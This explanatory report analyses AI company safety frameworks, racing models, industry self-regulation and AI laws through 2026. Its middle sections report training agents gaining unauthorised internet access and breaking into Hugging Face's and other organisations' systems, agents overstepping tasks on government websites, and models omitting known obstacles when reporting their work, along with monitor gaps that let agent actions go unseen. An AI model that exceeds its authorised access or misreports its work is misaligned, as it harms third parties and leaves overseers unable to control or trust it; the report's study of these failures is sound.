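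| May 2025 | 2.2 | Stopped requiring the current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors, and added public risk reports |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified that Anthropic may also consider pausing in other situations |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Let an outside trust that helps oversee the company request external reviews and approve the reviewers |

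Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has already contained the risk. It would then delay until its own safeguards were as good.

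Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI systems has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

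Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had said the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

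Critics saw a retreat from safety commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's changes a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of these experts share the Institute's concerns about AI.

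Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but they don't fully answer the critics. It already had competitors in 2023, so their existence was not a new reason to drop the promise. By its own account, the new facts were that governments had done less than it hoped and that the tests were less conclusive. A promise to pause is most useful when safeguards prove impossible, yet Anthropic gave that possibility as a reason to change the promise. In its favour, the company revised the policy openly, before reaching the levels where it expected to be unable to comply.

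In February 2026 Anthropic still described the risks as catastrophic and published a list of the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed, but it no longer promised to adopt all of them alone. Loss of awareness is therefore a poor explanation for the change.

### Conditions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has kept a firmer written rule. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for "Critical" models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". But it also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the risk has changed, announces the adjustment and remains more protective than its rival. An internal safety group advises on these decisions, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

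Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, included the option of pausing development if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, called for halting development of any model that reached its highest risk level. Both companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

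By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, all three wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that could be verified. None promised to stop first, and the proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause.

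### The break-in at Hugging Face

In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent accessing the internet without permission during training. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its wider significance. They fixed the immediate problem and let testing resume. From 11 July, agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing website Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.

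Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting, and the investigation connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, two days after the alarm.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which runs could restart. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and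 restarted it on 28 August, according to a later update.

Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI had also announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

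The delay was brief. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later, though it limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company built the model in its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. The release didn't necessarily break the framework, which requires sufficient safeguards rather than a ban, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

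OpenAI can recover from a two-week pause, but monitoring requires extra computing power for as long as it continues. The company estimated that checking its models' activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If a training run keeps 10,000 chips busy running a model, for example, OpenAI needs about 2,000 more to monitor it.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. This time the monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October without internet access.

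OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. That was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The September alert is better evidence, since nobody knew in advance what would happen, but it is only one case.

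Outside checks have still found weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

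In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its main model. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

It is unclear how much the delay improved the product. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. The new model was more likely than the original to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had held back GPT-6.1. It may still be better than GPT-6.1 in both respects, because OpenAI compared it with the original GPT-6 Astra instead.

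### What Anthropic, Meta and Google did

Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests dating back to April. In a post at the end of August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The table compares the responses of the two companies. OpenAI appears twice because its September response came after it had already tightened its safeguards.

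| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position beforehand | Safeguards required during development for Critical models | Monitoring required for training in which its strongest models use tools | Promises to delay only under conditions about competitors |
| When it learned | One team saw signs in late May, and investigators made the connection on 20 July | Within 15 minutes | By 30 July, for tests dating back to April |
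| When it disclosed | 21 July | By 25 September | 30 July |
| What it did | Stopped some research runs, paused training of models for release, expanded monitoring | Paused training of its most capable models | Halted some evaluations and paused some training |
| Cost | Two weeks of that training, a longer delay to the largest run, and continuing monitoring costs | 11 days | Several weeks' delay to the halted work |
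| Did it last? | Training resumed, monitoring continued | Training resumed without internet access | The pause was temporary, but further restrictions followed |

Incidents of this kind don't trigger any of Anthropic's conditional promises, so the company took these measures at its own discretion, six months after loosening its promise to pause. The weaker promise didn't prevent a cautious response, but outsiders would have had less to hold the company to if it had carried on.

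Anthropic took further steps in the autumn. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Pretraining is the initial phase in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data.

Meta and Google hadn't caused these break-ins but could read about them, which makes them useful comparisons. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. At the end of the month Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access. Companies restrict early access for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the incidents influenced Google.

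The lack of a similar public scandal at either company doesn't show that its agents behaved better, because a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer incidents. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Did direct experience matter more than warnings?

The timing of OpenAI's decision to expand monitoring suggests that experience influenced its safety practice. The company had long known that AI systems might escape control, and it already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. But its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools.

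OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra findings as reasons for the slowdown it described on 18 August. The Astra findings can't explain why it stopped research runs immediately after the break-in, more than two weeks before it announced its concerns about Astra, but they could explain part of the later pause and the strictest security rules.

In other cases, companies acted before any accident. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 on the basis of inconclusive tests. It says that its framework pushed it to develop better filters, and that it could afford them. OpenAI likewise slowed Astra after laboratory tests.

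But when these companies acted, they had test results for their own models and a written rule on what to do about them, not just abstract warnings. General awareness had not been enough to make OpenAI monitor every risky test or Anthropic keep its original promise. Specific evidence about a company's own system, from a test or a break-in, seems to have been more effective.

### Did preparation make the response faster?

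OpenAI could respond quickly partly because it already had a definition of the Critical level, a rule for models that might reach it, and monitors it could extend to more of its work. A company starting from nothing would probably have needed far longer than the month between the incident and OpenAI's August announcement.

Preparation helped much less with detection before July. OpenAI had a safety framework and an incident response plan when one of its teams saw the warning signs in May, but the information didn't lead the right people to stop the tests. OpenAI has since worked on clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who has to respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

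These changes seem to have helped, since OpenAI noticed the September incident in minutes rather than weeks. But the two incidents differed in scale, and agents that cause less disruption could be harder to spot. OpenAI's improvement also depended on the July incident, so it is as much evidence for the value of experience as for the value of preparation. The earlier framework covered what to do about a dangerous model, but OpenAI learned from the break-in what it had failed to monitor.

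### Did publicity and governments force the changes?

Publicity probably influenced what the companies disclosed. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI discovered its own role, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep that role secret. Anthropic made its announcement soon after, perhaps to avoid being exposed later or perhaps because OpenAI's experience had prompted it to check its own records.

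The US government had also shown it could interfere with releases. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Both companies therefore had reason to look careful that summer, whatever they believed about catastrophic risk.

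The September pause is harder to interpret because accounts of its cause differ. OpenAI attributed it to the model that gained internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* noted that it came shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI said training resumed 11 days after the pause began, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That puts the start at 20 September, before the news broke. But OpenAI may have counted from the day it stopped the one affected run, and paused the rest a few days later under public pressure.

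It is similarly unclear why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave a technical reason, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the decision came during a wider push within the industry to slow down. Commercial pressure then worked against slowing down. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from going public.

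The desire for good publicity explains the announcements better than it explains the monitoring. A company that only wanted better headlines could have announced a short pause and avoided the continuing expense of monitoring, which few customers will notice. Still, outsiders can't fully separate the effect of an incident from the effect of its publicity, because they rarely learn about breaches that companies discover privately, or whether the companies responded carefully or ignored them.

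By November the companies had to decide what to do before another public incident. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and that colleagues were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published four days earlier, described the company's safeguards from training through to release, and OpenAI told Axios that its safety requirements could delay launches. Neither company had committed to a general halt.

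## Why do companies fall short of what they know, and what makes them act?

OpenAI had long known that AI agents might escape control, but it began monitoring all its riskier tests only after some agents had escaped. Ignorance of the danger can't explain that delay, or TEPCO's failure to build a seawall. There are four other possible explanations, each calling for a different remedy: most of the harm would fall on outsiders, a careful company would fall behind its rivals, safety policies exist mainly for show, and nobody yet knows which safeguards work.

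### When the harm falls on others

Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The catastrophe would cost the company $200 million, which is everything it owns, and cost everyone else $10 billion. The company's expected gain from the precaution is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, so a fully informed company that cares only about its own money will decline it, even though society's expected gain is 2% of $10.2 billion, or $204 million.

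Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and better information does little to remove it. If the company had thought the precaution cut the risk by only 1 point, learning the true figure would raise its gain from $2 million to $4 million and leave its decision unchanged. The company would pay only for a cut of at least 5 points, whereas the precaution is worth its price to society if it cuts the risk by at least a tenth of a point. If the cut falls between those two figures, a self-interested company won't buy the precaution even when it knows how much the risk would fall.

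The risks that large companies choose to name fit this account, since they mention discrimination far more often than racing.

The obvious remedy is to make the company pay for more of the harm. In the example, it would buy the precaution if it stood to lose $500 million instead of $200 million. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat owner breached his duty of care by not fitting a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost very little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason the same way about a developer that skipped a cheap safeguard, even if its competitors skipped it too.

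But a company with $200 million in assets can't pay $500 million in damages. Nuclear operators have the same problem on a larger scale, and American law caps their liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Lawsuits therefore deter harms that a company could pay for and survive. For larger harms, a government has to require precautions or enough insurance in advance.

This explanation's weak point is its assumption that companies care only about their own money. The company in the example would buy the precaution if it gave outsiders' losses just 3% of the weight it gives its own. Several founders of frontier companies say they care a great deal about humanity's future, and an extinction would kill them too, so something else must be keeping their companies from taking precautions.

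### How a race changes the sums

Suppose the same precaution also delays a launch, and the delay makes the company 10 percentage points less likely to win a market worth $3 billion. The precaution would then cost the company $310 million. It would still cost society only about $10 million, because a rival would win the market instead. To accept the precaution, the company would have to value a stranger's dollar at $1.53 of its own.

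*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this temptation mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

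A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1/*n* chance. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). With two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

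The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to μ = 2, which makes skill matter more and corner-cutting less.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it neglects safety. When two teams know they are almost level, each is tempted to take fewer precautions than the other. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one safety level for every case, and with two teams its best choice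 is to be careful.

### Which information makes a race safer?

The result about information depends on the details of the model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) uses a similar model of rival states but reaches the more hopeful conclusion that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and drop their precautions, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race.

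Both models concern what rivals know about each other's abilities, rather than whether they know that a rival has stopped. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms whose technology becomes more dangerous as they develop it.

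If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. When each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race regardless of what they can observe. At middling levels of trust, finding out slightly faster can even do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has already stopped. Read cautiously, all three models suggest that companies should make their pauses easy to verify, and that publishing exactly how far ahead they are may not help.

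### Does the size of the danger slow anyone down?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, won't frighten everyone into stopping. If a company expects its rival to release an equally dangerous model next month, waiting doesn't protect anyone, including the company. It faces the same risk whether or not it waits, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. This holds only if waiting leaves the risk unchanged. If a delay leads to better safeguards or persuades a rival to slow down, the size of the danger does matter.

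Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they know the risk exactly. About 340 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate reward. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback at the finish, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

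Players who faced a maximum of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those who faced 60%, and people's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The opponent's last move did predict them, since players tended to answer an unsafe move with another. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers hadn't planned these last two analyses, so they need repeating, and a game between strangers is very different from a company's decisions. Still, many players raced even though the setback in this game fell on the player who took the risk.

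Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of racing from that of the externality, the risk each company imposes on the others. In a hypothetical scenario, three companies race from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists, taking 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that best served the companies' joint interests would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing the prize for arriving first would close more than 90% of that gap if it were done before removing the externality. The prize accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and its average share across both orders is 65%.

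These percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model shows that if companies do race this fast, impatience and indifference to outsiders are too weak to explain it. It can't show that the contest is strong, because Gan set the contest's strength at whatever level produces that speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize's average share falls to 44%.

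The remedy for a race is a rule that binds every company. In Gan's model, when one company slows alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. If every company has to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, but speed isn't limited, the model still gives a 54% chance of catastrophe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

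### Should a cautious company stay at the front?

Anthropic warns of catastrophe and also builds some of the most capable models in the world. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* starts from the belief that AI could begin to have an enormous impact within a decade. The argument is that if someone is going to build such systems anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. On this view, safety researchers need access to the most capable models because some dangers appear only in them, and a leading company has more influence over laws and industry practices than one that dropped out.

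The racing models give this some support. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can take precautions in proportion to its lead. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 allows complete safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, similarly finds that a state that is behind will sometimes hold back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, which makes it valuable for a careful state to lead.

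But a company that joins the race to make it safer also adds a competitor. With μ = 2, enmity at 1 and no information, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. Whether Anthropic added a competitor or replaced a more careless one depends on who would otherwise have hired its staff and won its investors, which nobody knows.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may undermine the safety research that is supposed to justify it. Much of that research consists of measuring how capable a model is and whether existing methods can control it, which is useful mainly to a company that is willing to hold back when the results are bad. Many control methods also work only up to a certain level of capability, so faster progress shortens the time they remain useful.

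Outsiders also may not be able to tell the strategy from ordinary competition. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the post, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and other models that advanced the frontier, and did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy. This is one critic's account of partly private conversations.

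The argument for staying at the front of AI development is reasonable up to a point, but companies can use it to justify almost any speed. It becomes testable once a company commits to using its lead to make time for safety work. Anthropic's current policy only partly makes this commitment, because its promise to delay doesn't apply when the race is close.

### Are safety frameworks just for show?

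In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the original account of decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal structures from its daily work. They argued that a school or a company gains support by having the departments, plans and procedures that society regards as proper. These may get in the way of the daily work, so managers keep the two apart by setting vague goals, avoiding close inspection and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

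In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac showed that some large American companies had announced plans to buy back their own shares, which pleased investors, and then hadn't carried them out. Companies were more likely to do this when the chief executive had more power over the board. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out that companies can also carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. They expected this to become more common as outsiders got better at checking whether companies followed their own rules.

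Safety frameworks fit the theory in some respects. Meyer and Rowan would expect vague goals and little inspection, and SaferAI found that none of the twelve published frameworks set a measurable target for its safeguards. Research on other reforms suggests that early adopters tend to want the reform itself, while later ones want to look respectable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks first, and these average 29% on SaferAI's scale, compared with 16% for the other nine. But the first three companies are also richer than most of the others and have had more time to revise them.

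Some frameworks have changed expensive decisions, which a policy that exists purely for show shouldn't do. OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons before anyone could prove they were necessary. Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause because it expected to be unable to keep it. If the policy were purely for show, the company could have left the more reassuring promise in place and ignored it.

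xAI, which dropped thresholds that its own model had exceeded, fits the theory better. The fairest conclusion is that decoupling describes some companies and some clauses, and that it explains the industry's vague promises better than its broken ones.

The remedy is for someone outside the company to compare the policy with the work. Even a policy adopted for show may eventually help, because the company has to hire people to run it. András Tilcsik studied a government agency in post-communist Europe that had adopted new budgeting rules largely for appearance. The specialists it recruited believed in the rules and, once they had enough influence, put them into practice.

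### Not knowing which measures work

A company may also hesitate because it doesn't know whether a precaution will work. If the $10 million precaution has only a 50% chance of working, society's expected gain falls from $204 million to $102 million, which is still far more than the price. But a company that cared about outsiders just enough to buy a proven safeguard would now decline. Doubts about whether a precaution works matter most for companies that are otherwise close to acting.

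The knowledge-deficit model is only partly right. Frontier companies know in general terms that their models could be dangerous, but they can't say how much a given filter reduces the danger.

Ignorance is a poor excuse, though, for neglecting measures that plainly work. Most of the companies that made promises to the White House had disclosed almost nothing about protecting their models from theft, although other industries have guarded valuable secrets for decades. Ignorance can also be convenient for a company. TEPCO, for example, commissioned a three-year study of a danger it had already calculated.

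More testing would help, but no company has enough reason to pay for it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, spends a year discovering that a popular kind of filter fails against users who keep trying. If it publishes the finding, every competitor benefits, while Larkfield bears the cost and the embarrassment. It may therefore keep quiet or never run the test. Companies would learn faster if they had to share the failures they find.

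### How American nuclear operators began inspecting each other

The American nuclear industry had this problem in 1979. In the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there recovered in time, but the lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

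Within nine months of the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and reading their procedures. INPO grades the plant and presents the results to its managers. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

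Reactor performance improved a great deal. The average American reactor had several automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and less than one a year by 2000. Reactors also went from producing under 60% of their maximum output to around 90%. INPO was not solely responsible, because the government tightened its own rules after the accident and electricity companies had strong financial reasons to keep reactors running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

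The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other", because another meltdown anywhere could have closed the whole industry. The law reinforced this by giving each operator a direct financial interest in the others' safety. If one reactor has an accident that exceeds its own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, nowadays more than $100 million per reactor.

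Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage.

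AI companies have a stake in each other's safety, because a disaster at one would bring strict rules for all. But they also compete, whereas most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost nothing by sharing a good idea. An inspector from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy could keep that information from competitors, though they would know less about the latest models than a competitor's engineers do.

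### What happened when companies had to publish their emissions

From late 2013 the United Kingdom required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to reduce them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell too, so the companies weren't simply producing less.

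Hardly any of the information was new. Regulated factories already had to report verified emissions to a public European register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies also gave figures to a voluntary scheme. Now each company's total also appeared in its annual report, where investors, customers and staff would see it. Downar and colleagues compare the effect to a pillory. That effect fits badly with the idea that people act once they learn the facts, because managers could have added up their own emissions years earlier.

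The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 draft, Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14–18%, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law. The published study's estimate is more cautious and rests on independently checked figures, but 24 companies is a small group. The law also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the reduction. A factory can also lower its own emissions by buying electricity instead of generating it, which may only move the pollution elsewhere.

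American mining offers a closer parallel to AI safety. Downar and colleagues cite research that found safety improved in mines after a law made their owners list the mines' safety violations in financial reports, although the violations were already public.

An AI developer would be harder to shame in this way because catastrophic risk has no standard unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every factory, and an inspector can check it. But two companies can both write that they "assess risks rigorously" and mean very different things, and Saeri and colleagues note that no framework standardises what companies in general should disclose about AI. A law closer to the British one would require companies to report useful numbers that already exist, such as how often testers get past a filter or what share of an agent's activity a company monitors.

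### Have AI laws changed what companies do?

By December 2026 two sets of legal duties on the most advanced AI were in force, and a third was weeks away.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
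| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

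The strictest European duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the law presumes a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A company with €20 billion in sales could owe the EU €600 million in fines, while California's maximum fine for one violation would be negligible for a company of that size.

California's law may matter more because it makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. A developer that ignored its framework before 2026 risked bad publicity, but now it is breaking the law and the state's attorney general can sue it. The law also forbids materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general will often depend on the company, a whistleblower or a journalist to reveal a violation. Illinois's SB 315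 addresses that gap with audits, which would bring AI oversight closer to INPO's inspections if the auditors can watch tests and question staff instead of only reading documents.

The clearest change so far is in companies' written policies. Even xAI and Meta published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. This is evidence that a law can make reluctant companies adopt a policy, but we can infer little from it about their safeguards.

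The laws may not cover incidents like the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. California's duties were in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the theft of some private data may not have counted. Both companies announced their incidents anyway, and the new monitoring was a response to the break-ins, not to a legal order.

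Researchers could learn more by comparing developers just above California's revenue threshold with those just below it, but too few companies are above it.

### The case against more rules

Sceptics of these laws worry that companies will comply on paper and change nothing else. Kierans and colleagues, who favour more documentation, describe this happening in Japan before 2011, when nuclear safety procedures were formally correct but serious problems persisted. Bromley and Powell's theory predicts that if regulators check only whether an AI company followed its framework, the company will follow it carefully, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

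Enforcement could even make the frameworks weaker. If the state can sue over every sentence, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. "We will stop training if a test shows X" becomes "we will consider appropriate measures". California requires each large developer to have a framework but lets the company choose most of its contents, so a vague one is the safest to publish. A legal minimum, such as a standard test that every developer must run and report, would reduce the incentive to be vague.

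Critics also complain that the burden of the rules outweighs their benefits. The engineers who understand a model's weaknesses are often the only people who can write the required reports, and reports for Sacramento, Brussels or Albany take time they could spend attacking the filter. Rules based on revenue also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Supporters can reply that the largest developers can afford the staff, and that a study of the British emissions law found no significant effect on companies' profit margins. The study's 2020 draft, however, had found a 9% rise in production costs, almost offset by higher sales. In China, a reporting law reduced local pollution, but the companies' returns fell.

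Nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate of either the costs or the benefits for AI. The cost would be easier to justify if regulators asked for fewer descriptions and more results. A developer that had to publish each quarter how often outside testers defeated its safeguards would need only one table, and its managers would have a number to improve before the next quarter's report.
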